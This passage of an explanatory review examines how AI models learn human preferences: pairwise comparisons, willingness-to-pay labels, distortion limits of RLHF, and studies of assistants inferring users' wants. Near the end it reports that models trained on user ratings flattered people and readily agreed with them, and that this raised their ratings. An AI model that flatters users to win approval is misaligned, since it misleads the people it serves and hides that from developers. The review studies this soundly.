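Developers rarely observe these frequencies anyway, because most datasets compare each pair of answers only once. The reward model has to estimate them from similar comparisons. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers who collect several judgements keep only the majority's choice. A pair that split the raters 51 to 49 is then recorded the same way as one on which they all agreed.

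### Two developers, one set of comparisons

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no other formula can fully solve the problem if the data contain only rankings. Suppose a developer compares pairs of answers without making a mistake, and an algorithm must use these comparisons to pick the model the developer would like best from those it could produce. No algorithm can do this for every developer and every set of possible models, however many comparisons it has.

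Two models that differ on two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose model A gives a better answer about a drug dose and model B writes a better birthday poem. Noor is building a health assistant, while Felix is building a greeting card app and expects hardly any medical questions.

| | Value of A's better dose answer | Value of B's better poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 100 | 1 | A |
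| Felix | 1 | 5 | B |

Noor and Felix both prefer A's answer about the dose and B's poem. Because they agree on every comparison, they supply identical data, so an algorithm must choose the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because Noor and Felix would agree on those too.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often an algorithm will choose badly. If one model gives better answers to almost every prompt, most developers will prefer it. The theorem also assumes that raters never choose the worse answer by mistake. If they did so exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, enough repeated comparisons would reveal how much better one answer was than another. The examples of the typo and the drug dose are reasons to doubt that raters' mistakes follow this formula.

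Training does seem to involve such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with DPO. The average fit improved, but the fit to 27 percent of them became worse than at the start.

### Labels in dollars

Their remedy is to ask labellers for their willingness to pay (WTP) to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers from two public collections of conversations. They earned about $15 an hour and didn't have to pay the sums they named. Naming a sum made each pair take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer. One labeller valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper list of data structures at 6.34. Getting a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" was valued at only 0.13.

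The training method makes the difference between two answers' scores match the stated payment. If a labeller would pay $5 for one correction and $1 for another, the first counts five times as much. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method always finds the developer's preferred model if there are enough accurate labels and utility is quasi-linear in money.

They tested the method in 401 cases, each with two models that differed on only three prompts. A labeller compared the answers, stated a payment for each improvement, and then said which model was better overall. Training on payments selected the right model in 90.3 percent of cases, compared with 83.3 percent for ordinary DPO, counting either choice as right when the labeller was indifferent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the labeller had a preference in 36 of these. Training on payments selected the preferred model in 32 of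 the 36, and DPO did so in the other four.

That is good evidence that the sums contained information the comparisons lacked. But a labeller who had just written down $5, $1 and $1 could answer the question about the whole model by adding them up, which would make the sums look more accurate than they were. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the difference may be partly luck.

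In a more realistic test, they used each method to train a chatbot based on the language model Mistral-7B. They then checked how often each version ranked the better answer higher in pairs it had not been trained on.

| Held-out pairs | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
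| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on the payments hardly changed the share of pairs the chatbot got right, but it did better on substance and worse on style, as we would expect if labellers offered more for corrections that mattered. On a separate test, it won 5.9 percent of contests against GPT-4, compared with 3.8 percent for the version trained on comparisons.

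The sizes of these differences are less trustworthy than their direction. Most of these results are close to the 50 percent of pairs that a coin toss would get right, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. The results also changed greatly with a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. Across three values of that setting, the version trained on payments ranked between 34 and 65 percent of all pairs correctly, but it did better than the other version on the weighted measures each time.

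Some of the checks also use WTP to judge a method that was designed to match WTP. The largest gain in the table is almost 4 percentage points, and it appears when pairs are weighted by stated payment. Training on payments also reduced the error in predicting other payments by 56 percent. This shows that the labels were more than noise, but it doesn't show that they measured importance. The importance weights are a more independent check because they came from another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With those weights, the gain was 3 points.

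In a separate simulation, Whitfill and Slocum treated a reward model's scores as the true values. Training on how much better one answer was than another produced a 50 percent higher average score than training only on which answer was better. This suggests accurate information about strength of preference would be very useful, but the simulation doesn't test whether people can supply it.

### Which criticisms of willingness to pay apply

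The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences and never compares people, so the objection that rich people offer more doesn't affect it. Quasi-linear utility is also a reasonable approximation when only one person is involved and the sums are small.

The data came from five people standing in for that developer, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's sums by the standard deviation of those sums. This removes the difference when one labeller is richer and offers ten times as much for everything, but it can also remove differences that matter. If one labeller prices three spelling corrections at $1, $2 and $3, and another prices three medical corrections at $10, $20 and $30, both sets become 1, 2 and 3. Each pair in the training data had only one labeller, so nobody could check for this by comparing two people's sums for the same correction. Assigning pairs at random would largely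 prevent the problem, because each labeller would then see a similar mixture.

Scaling also cancels hypothetical bias if each labeller exaggerates every sum by the same factor. But Murphy and colleagues found that people exaggerate large sums more than small ones, which would make the most valuable corrections count for too much. Scope insensitivity would make them count for too little. With an elasticity of 0.2, a labeller would offer only 2.5 times as much for a correction that mattered 100 times as much. Labellers who see many pairs may be more sensitive to scope than survey respondents who see only one quantity, but the experiments don't test this.

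The labeller also isn't going to take the drug, so the correct dose may be worth nothing to them. The instructions asked for the most they would happily spend to get the better answer, so labellers had to imagine being the user or judge how much the correction mattered in general. The amounts they gave probably reflect how important the correction felt more than any benefit to themselves. That would be a serious flaw if the aim were to measure the labellers' welfare, but felt importance is closer to what a developer wants to know.

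The experiments also don't show that money is the best scale, because the dataset includes some labels for which Whitfill and Slocum asked people to value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

### Strength without money

A simpler option is to let raters say that an answer is "slightly better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that datasets increasingly include such labels, but most training methods handle them with improvised rules, such as adding a fixed margin for each level. Its method instead learns from the data how large a difference in scores each level represents. For example, "slightly better" might cover differences up to 0.8, and "much better" those above 2. The method predicted raters' labels to within one level about 85 percent of the time. These labels could separate the typo from the drug dose, but the top level would still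 include both bad mistakes and fatal ones.

*ResponseRank* tries to infer strength of preference from response time, without asking raters for it. It sorts each rater's comparisons by response time and trains the model to give larger differences to the faster ones. Comparing times only within one rater's work prevents a slow reader from seeming to have weak preferences. In simulations, the method matched Bradley–Terry training while using 61 to 83 percent as much data. But response time could mislead in the same way as frequency, because people spot an obvious typo quickly and may need a while to check a drug dose.

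Some values concern a model's answers as a whole rather than any single answer. Suppose Noor wants her assistant to be equally accurate for patients who write in English and in Hindi. For any one question, she prefers the more accurate answer, and so would someone who cares only about average accuracy. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) proves that comparisons of this kind can't reveal some values that concern a whole decision rule. Payments for single answers have the same limitation. The proof that payments identify the best model assumes that a model's value is the sum of the values of its answers, which rules out Noor's concern for equality.

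Flanigan and Si also object to forcing people to choose. A rater may see strong reasons on both sides, or no reason on either, and a forced choice makes these cases look like ordinary preferences. In their simulations, letting people say they couldn't decide often reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the reasons are close to balanced or that neither side matters.

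### When users disagree

Most AI models serve many people, so a developer may want to know which answer would give users the highest average utility. This requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which was not necessary for the theorem about a single developer.

Suppose 60 users slightly prefer answer A and 40 strongly prefer answer B:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
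| 60 users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 users | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 60 percent of comparisons and the developer picks it. Users then get an average of 0.40, when the best achievable average is 0.66. Dividing 0.66 by 0.40 gives a distortion of 1.65. A distortion of 1 means nothing was lost, and 2 means users get half of what they could have had.

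The loss can be smaller when people hesitate over small differences. If each user chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in utility multiplied by β, a measure of how reliably people choose what they prefer.

| | The 60 users choose A | The 40 users choose A | A's share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 62% | 2% | 38% |
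| β = 20 | 88% | almost never | 53% |
| No mistakes | 100% | never | 60% |

When β is 5, the larger group is so undecided that B wins, which is the right result. When β is 20, even a slight preference produces a fairly consistent choice, so A wins. The 40 users can't do much to offset this, because the rate at which they choose B can't exceed 100 percent.

Using payments instead of choices might not help, because the 60 could outbid the 40 if they were much richer. Scaling each user's payments across many prompts would remove the advantage of wealth. But, like equal budgets in quadratic voting, it would give everyone similar influence even if some cared more than others.

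### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that some loss is unavoidable even with an unlimited number of users. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for every population when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 10 for β = 20.

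The proof uses a population in which the best answer can't be identified from comparisons. Take β = 5 and suppose that 2.5 percent of users get a utility of 1 from a special answer and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The small group nearly always chooses the special answer and the large group chooses against it slightly more than half the time, so every answer wins half of its comparisons. But the special answer has an average utility of about 0.025, roughly 2.5 times that of any other. A developer can only guess which answer is special, and with many answers the guess will usually be wrong.

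RLHF can do worse than this limit. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, RLHF ranks answers by how often each beats a randomly drawn competitor. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which tends to favour widely acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others dislike. The scores also depend on which competitors are in the pool, so adding near-copies of one answer can change the ranking of the rest.

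For large β, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum. If developers also require the model to stay close to its earlier behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when the reward model learns mostly from comparisons with one common answer, but the requirement leaves the language model to choose mainly between two other answers whose relative scores are unreliable.

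An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time. It doesn't give answers scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case distortion equals the minimum, with or without the restriction.

These are worst cases, and real users may not resemble the populations in the proofs. Users' utilities also have to share a scale from 0 to 1, so distortion depends on the same contested comparisons between people as other measures of average welfare. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank AI models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes. The results are still a reason for caution about these rankings, because the model that wins most often may not be the one that helps people most on average.

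Asking each person for more than one comparison can help. Halpern and colleagues point out that with only one comparison each, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. But the analysis must track which answers came from the same person, which ordinary voting rules don't do.

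### Losing strength when everyone agrees

Distortion can occur even when users agree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) assumes that everyone shares the same values, and treats the prompts as voters. A model can't learn a separate strategy for every prompt, so training has to favour strategies that work well in general.

Suppose a model can either answer directly or check its work first. On seven ordinary problems out of ten, both strategies give the right answer and raters slightly prefer the shorter response. On the other three, the direct answer is wrong.

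| | Value on each of 7 ordinary problems | Value on each of 3 tricky problems | Average | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Checks its work | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 |

If the model can't tell in advance which problems are tricky, it should check every time. But training it on which response wins each comparison would teach it to answer directly, without checking. The distortion would be 1.36, meaning that always checking would give 1.36 times the average utility of answering directly.

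Zhao and colleagues prove that a loss like this is possible for any pretrained model and any method of training on comparisons, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In the worst case, the distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies available to the model. Random errors don't necessarily help, because using them requires knowing exactly how they depend on the strength of a preference. Under one plausible formula for this dependence, the worst case is still bad.

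One test of whether raters penalise checking used 50 reasoning problems, each with two correct answers, one of which went back over earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, chose the more direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Human raters might choose differently. Preferring the more direct of two correct answers is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't measure how useful the checking would have been if the first attempt had been wrong. Developers can avoid penalising checking in mathematics and programming by automatically rewarding correct results. This is harder in tasks that people have to judge, such as planning a trip.

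A little information about strength of preference can recover much of what comparisons lose. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps distortion below a fixed limit by asking some cardinal questions, which measure how strong a preference is. The number of these questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Raters might provide such information by flagging especially bad answers, for example. If this works in practice, developers wouldn't need to collect a payment for every pair.

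### Different answers for different groups

Developers can also reduce distortion by giving different users different answers. If half of users want only a technical explanation and half want only a simple one, no single answer can satisfy more than half of them, but a model can satisfy everyone if it has information about which explanation each user wants.

But groups overlap, and a user may be both a beginner and a parent. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns from one comparison per user and takes into account all the groups each user belongs to. With enough data, its worst-case distortion within every group is no higher than the minimum that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. The distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer, if the model is allowed to give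 that answer.

They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by characteristics such as age, gender and expertise. They gave the method only simulated comparisons and used the ratings as the true utilities. Its average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which learns one policy for everyone. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning was worse than random choice for some groups. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of people rating answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the distortion was 1.07 for the method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

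The coffee result is more informative because the ratings came from real people. But Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included some groups whose tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that treats groups differently. The calculations also assume that ratings are equally spaced and mean the same thing to everyone.

### Why people might exaggerate

A developer who knew how strong everyone's preferences were would still have to decide how to combine them. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to choose a model that maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, while limiting how much harm it may do to any person or group. The developer has to choose the weights and limits, which comparisons can't supply.

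Asking about strength also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If a system adds up reported strengths and Noor's concern about drug doses has a true strength of 10, she can gain influence by reporting 1,000. Users who will live with the result have this incentive, but paid labellers mostly don't. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that holding a separate vote on each decision can remove the incentive if each vote records only which option a person prefers. Choosing one person at random and following that person's preferences also works. Both methods prevent exaggeration by ignoring how much more one person cares than another.

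Real payments could discourage users from exaggerating their preferences while still recording how strong those preferences are, as they do in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. But users with more money could then afford more influence over the model.

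## Telling an AI what one wants, and showing it by choosing

Raters who compare answers help to train a model that will serve many people, whereas an AI assistant that shops for someone needs to learn what that one person wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an assistant to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The assistant might buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have refused but didn't think to rule out. Next time, the traveller could write a fuller instruction or let the assistant see which flights they chose in the past.

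### Thirteen choices or a written instruction

Ellis and Huang compared these two methods in an online experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each person first chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. After that, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the agents. One randomly drawn choice, made by either the person or an agent, determined a bonus payment, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write a useful instruction.

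The agents ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how well they predicted the new choices, depending on what information they had about the person.

| What the agent received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy problems | 68% |
| The person's own instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
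| All 13 choices | 74% |

The 3-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically clear but small, at about four tenths of a choice per person. Two choices were enough to match the instruction if they came from harder problems. They had to add only about 6 points, because an agent that knew nothing about the person was already right 65 percent of the time. A standard economic model that estimates each person's attitude to risk from the 13 choices did as well as the AI, at 75 percent.

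The better method also varied from person to person. Choices worked better for 46 percent of people and instructions for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked people which they would rather give an agent. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the one that worked better for them, which is not significantly more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Most people picked the method they believed was at least as good, but their beliefs were often wrong. They had little evidence to judge by, because they decided before making the choices on which the agents would be tested.

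### Why the instructions fell short

Ellis and Huang think people struggle to put their preferences into words. The instructions people wrote averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and were much less likely to mention expected value. Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey the necessary information.

But Claude wrote its instructions by looking at the 13 choices, so they summarize what people chose and don't show what people would have written if they had been better at expressing themselves. The result also depends on which model writes the instructions. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its instructions were right only 71 percent of the time.

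Instructions did worst for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory. Suppose Hugo prefers $30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $45. If we divide both probabilities by four, he now prefers a 20 percent chance of $45 to a 25 percent chance of $30. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because dividing both probabilities by the same number should leave his preference unchanged. Many people choose as Hugo does, perhaps because they especially value certainty.

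The experiment gave people four opportunities to show patterns of this kind, including the reverse of Hugo's. Among those who showed none, the two methods did about equally well. For each additional pattern a person showed, the instruction was 4.1 percentage points less accurate and the choices were 2.6 points less accurate. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Some of them may instead have described a rule they would like to follow and then not followed it.

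### Predicting a choice and knowing what matters

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it treats people's later choices as the correct answers. Suppose Ruth instructs her agent to pick whichever lottery pays more on average. In the first round she takes a certain $40 over a 50 percent chance of $100, and in the second she again takes the certain amount in a similar problem. The agent that has seen her earlier choices gets a point, and the agent that follows her instruction doesn't. Yet Ruth may have chosen out of fear both times, and she might prefer an agent that sticks to her rule. If so, the agent that followed her instruction better matched what mattered to her.

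The result is therefore good evidence that choices predict similar choices slightly better than instructions do, but it doesn't show that choices reveal what people care about. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that someone's true preferences may be unclear when their words and choices conflict, for example because they give in to temptation or want to look good.

Researchers could learn more from the 25 percent of cases in which the two agents made different predictions. They could show each person both options, along with their own instruction, and ask which option they would want an agent to pick. This would still rely on a judgement made at one moment, but people would make it knowing about the conflict.

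Assistants that have both kinds of evidence already have to resolve such conflicts. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the choices and the instruction, Claude followed the instruction in 67 percent of the conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49 percent. Ellis and Huang think the difference may reflect how the two companies train their models. Whatever the reason, the assistant Ruth used would partly determine whether her words or her choices counted for more, and she probably wouldn't know it.

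### Broad priorities and specific requests

Most people use AI models for conversation, where their preferences are harder to determine than in choices between lotteries. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied these preferences using PRISM, a public collection of ratings from late 2023. First, 1,396 people rated how important seven qualities of an AI model's answers were to them, including factual accuracy, safety and creativity. They then had about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same question, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 ratings of answers from 21 models.

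If people reward what they say they value, those who care most about accuracy should give more credit for it than other people do. To test this, Chen and colleagues measured each quality in the answers in three ways. The first was a simple text measure, such as counting numbers and names as a sign that an answer was factual. The second combined 12 text features to best match people's perceptions. The third used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, rather than the text itself. The table shows how many more rating points a quality earned, on average, from people who gave it a higher priority.

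| How the researchers measured the quality | Extra points from people who gave it higher priority |
|---|---|
| Simple text measure | 0.08 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Combination of text features | 0.42 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 |

So people who said they valued accuracy favoured models that others found accurate, but they didn't favour answers with more numbers and names. The link between stated priorities and choices was specific to each quality, since it disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired priorities with the wrong qualities, such as concern for safety with how creative a model seemed. Even the largest effect was under one point on a scale of 100.

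An analyst who had used only the text measures would have concluded that people's stated priorities had nothing to do with their ratings. This would have been largely because the measures were poor, since readers hardly found answers with more numbers and names more factual. They did find longer answers more factual, but nobody checked whether those answers were. People who care about accuracy may therefore reward models that only appear accurate, and a developer who trained a model on their ratings would have no way to notice.

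Length had a larger effect on ratings than any other feature of the text, though the survey hadn't asked about it. A typical increase in length raised an answer's rating by 5.6 points. Some people asked for shorter or longer answers in their written comments, which gave the researchers information that the seven priorities didn't. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave more. The software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of these requests, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

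Chen and colleagues also tested whether knowing about a person helps to predict which of two answers that person will rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8 percent of the time. The person's comments in other conversations were the most useful personal information, and adding them raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Adding people's stated priorities didn't help, and their demographic details made the predictions slightly worse. A better statistical model with no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

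The analysis found lasting differences in what people wanted, especially in how much they liked long answers. But about six conversations per person were too few to measure those differences. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's tastes from two separate halves of their conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. Two choices could be informative in the lottery experiment because lotteries differ only in their prizes and probabilities. Each choice between two answers to a question about religion or divorce tells us much less, because the answers can differ in hundreds of ways.

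The models in PRISM are also old, and they had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words. With today's longer answers, people might not reward extra length in the same way.

### Ratings, bids and behaviour

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited people from the PRISM study back after two years, and 530 took part. Each talked to four versions of the language model Llama side by side, without knowing which was which. They did this four times, discussing their values, a controversial topic, their emotional wellbeing and anything else they liked. One version was the standard model. A second had extra training on everyone's ratings from the earlier study, and a third was also trained on the individual's own ratings. The fourth was the standard model with a written description of the person.

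After each set of conversations, people ranked the four versions, rated each from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The table compares the average ratings and bids with those for the standard model.

| Version | Rating | Weekly bid |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Also trained on the person's own ratings | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
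| Given a written description of the person | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

As in the study by Chen and colleagues, most of the improvement came from what people had in common. Learning from the individual's own ratings added only about 1.5 points.

The written description did worse than no description at all. This is only weak evidence that showing an AI what one wants works better than telling it, because few of the descriptions resembled an instruction that someone would write for an assistant. Some contained only facts such as age and employment, and the others were summaries by an AI model. The descriptions also led to shorter answers, which accounts for much of the worse performance, and a more capable model might have made better use of them.

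Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict a person's preference from a description of that person. They gave GPT-4o each person's demographic details and what the person had written about their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then showed it the person's four conversations and asked it to pick the person's favourite. It was right 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

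People didn't always agree with themselves either. Their ratings and rankings put the same version first 68.8 percent of the time, and their ratings and bids did so 72.3 percent of the time. Ratings, rankings and bids matched people's behaviour much less often, agreeing with it on the favourite only about 30 to 39 percent of the time, depending on the measures. Kirk and colleagues measured behaviour by which version people wrote to first after seeing the opening answers and how much they wrote to each.

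This doesn't show that the ratings were wrong. People may write more to a model because they enjoy talking to it or because it has misunderstood them. Everyone also had to talk to all four versions for a couple of minutes, so their behaviour was less free than it would be at home. A better behavioural test would be to see which version people were still using a month later.

### What agreement between ratings and bids can show

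Ratings and bids may agree because both measure how valuable each version is to the person, or only because both express how much the person liked the conversation. On the attitude account of contingent valuation, naming a sum expresses a feeling, much as a rating does. Bids agreed with ratings even more closely than rankings did, which fits that account. People also gave all of these answers within a few minutes, so some may have tried to be consistent.

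The instructions described a form of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, but nobody received a subscription, and Kirk and colleagues treat the bids as hypothetical. The average bid was only $2.96, and people bid about 50 cents less for each correct answer they gave to test questions about what a buyer would pay. Adjusting for this didn't change the differences between the versions. The bids therefore seem to be a better guide to which version people preferred than to how much any version was worth.

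The bids also depended more on the bidder than on the model. About 62 percent of the variation in bids came from some people generally bidding more than others, compared with 23 percent for ratings. Higher bidders might be richer, keener on AI or more inclined to name large sums, so adding up everybody's bids would give these people more influence over which version to offer.

Researchers could run a scope test to find out whether bids contain information that ratings don't. They would offer some people a week's subscription and others a year's. If the average bid was $3 for a week and $4 for a year, it would be hard to believe that the bids measured how much people valued the subscription.

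The difference matters because people can like an answer that doesn't benefit them. In the same study, an AI model grading the conversations scored the two versions trained on people's ratings half a point higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, for flattering people and readily agreeing with them. Each additional point was associated with ratings about 2.3 points higher, after allowing for length and three other traits. If bids reflect the same liking as ratings, training a model on bids would encourage flattery too, and the agreement between the two measures would give developers false confidence.

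People also have views about how an assistant should learn what they want. Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate how acceptable various methods were, from 0 to 100. Written preferences scored about 76, ratings about 73, reading a person's entire chat history 64, and watching their face or eyes with a camera 36. Even if an assistant could learn more from watching people than from asking them, many would object to being watched.

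### When the assistant fills the gaps

A user who asks an AI to book a room near the station hasn't said how much extra to spend on a better view. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, examined what AI models do in such cases. They told each model that it made all of a user's decisions, then gave it 240 different pairs of hotel rooms and had it choose one room from each. The rooms differed in view, floor, price and four other features. The researchers used the choices to estimate an implied WTP for each feature, as in a choice experiment with people. The table compares some of the results with estimates from a 2015 study of guests at a hotel in Hong Kong. Amounts are in Hong Kong dollars per night (HK$100 is about US$13).

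| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Beer and wine in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |

All three models would spend far more than the guests on club access and a refundable booking, but less on a view. The models knew nothing about the user, so these sums are defaults that apply when the user hasn't mentioned a feature, not a description of any traveller's preferences. Llama's figure for club access is more than 1,600 dollars, the largest price difference between any two rooms, so if two rooms were otherwise identical, Llama would usually pick the one with club access whatever the difference in price.

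The defaults also depended on how the rooms were described. When Reusens and colleagues cut the details about the club's breakfasts and its evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, the models' average WTP for the club fell by nearly half. When they added a few words about sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view, the view's value almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions of its expensive rooms.

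Information about the user had even larger effects. Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company would pay for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. GPT-4o's implied value for club access rose to 12,730 dollars and Gemini's to 92,562. These figures are so far above any price in the experiment that they show only that price barely affected the models' choices. When told that the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. A real student might pay a few dollars more for a booking they could cancel, but would probably not think to mention it in an instruction.

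Showing the models three of the user's past choices didn't reliably solve the problem. When the user had picked the more expensive room each time, the implied value of club access became 6 to 10 times as high. The user might have chosen those rooms for the view, but the models seem to have learned that the user likes to spend money.

Newer models may have more sensible defaults, and Gemini, the most recent of the three, gave the steadiest answers when the wording changed. But a model that matched the hotel guests' averages exactly would still be wrong for many people. The guests valued a harbour view at 771 dollars on average, which is too high for a traveller who arrives at midnight and leaves before dawn.

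### What each study treats as the right answer

The four studies seem to disagree about whether words or choices work better, but they test them against different standards.

| Study | Evidence about the person | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Huang | 13 choices or a written instruction | the person's choices soon afterwards |
| Chen and colleagues | stated priorities, comments and earlier ratings | the person's ratings of other answers |
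| Kirk and colleagues | earlier ratings or a written description | rankings, ratings and bids just after a conversation |
| Reusens and colleagues | nothing, a short description or past choices | none, though they compare the results with hotel guests |

The first two studies each judge the methods against a standard that is the same kind of evidence as one of the methods being tested. This favours past choices when the aim is to predict choices, and past ratings when the aim is to predict ratings. If Ellis and Huang had instead asked people to approve or reject a general rule for their agent, written instructions might have performed best. Past ratings helped surprisingly little in the study by Chen and colleagues, given that the standard favoured them.

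None of the studies measures whether people were better off because of what the AI did, or whether they would still approve of it a year later. This hardly matters for a hotel room, since most people know by the next morning whether they are happy with it. It matters more when an assistant gives career advice or manages someone's charitable donations.

### Moral and long-term concerns

The finding that two choices can replace an instruction probably won't extend to moral questions, because it depends on most people having similar attitudes to a narrow set of lotteries. If Imani gives to a cancer charity and a food bank, an assistant can't tell from those donations whether she would also give to an animal shelter, or whether she chose the food bank because it is local, but she could answer both questions in one sentence.

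The difference between broad priorities and specific requests seems more likely to carry over. If Imani tells her assistant that animal welfare matters to her, it can infer little about which eggs to buy. It would learn more by asking whether she minds eating eggs from farms that kill male chicks. Her answer might conflict with what she usually buys, and then the assistant would have to ask about that too.

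People's moral choices are also an inconsistent standard for testing an AI. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), US adults chose between values that might guide an AI system, such as safety and honesty. They saw every pair of values twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gave the same answer about 79 percent of the time. Even an AI that predicted all of their first answers correctly would therefore match only about 79 percent of their second answers. People took about nine seconds longer on the pairs where they changed their answer, which suggests that they were close to indifferent and not just careless. An assistant that confidently predicted one answer on such a pair would misrepresent how weak the preference was, even if the prediction was correct.

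Sometimes a person's choice hides a conflict that they could have described. Flanigan and Si describe someone helping to design a rule for which of two groups of people to save from a runaway trolley. They want the rule to save as many people as possible and also to save members of their own immediate family. If their sister is in the smaller group, they have to give up one of these aims, and an observer sees only the one they kept. They could easily tell a researcher about both, though they might not be able to explain how to weigh them.

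What people say they want may also be a steadier guide over long periods. When Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. That is encouraging, but people can easily agree with a general statement they wrote themselves, and 47 percent made changes when given the chance.

A study of long-term concerns would have to follow people for months and ask what they thought of the decisions an assistant had made for them. Even then, the assistant might have changed the standard by which they judged it. Someone who has used a flattering assistant for a year may have come to expect flattery, and would then rate the assistant highly for a habit they might once have asked it to avoid.
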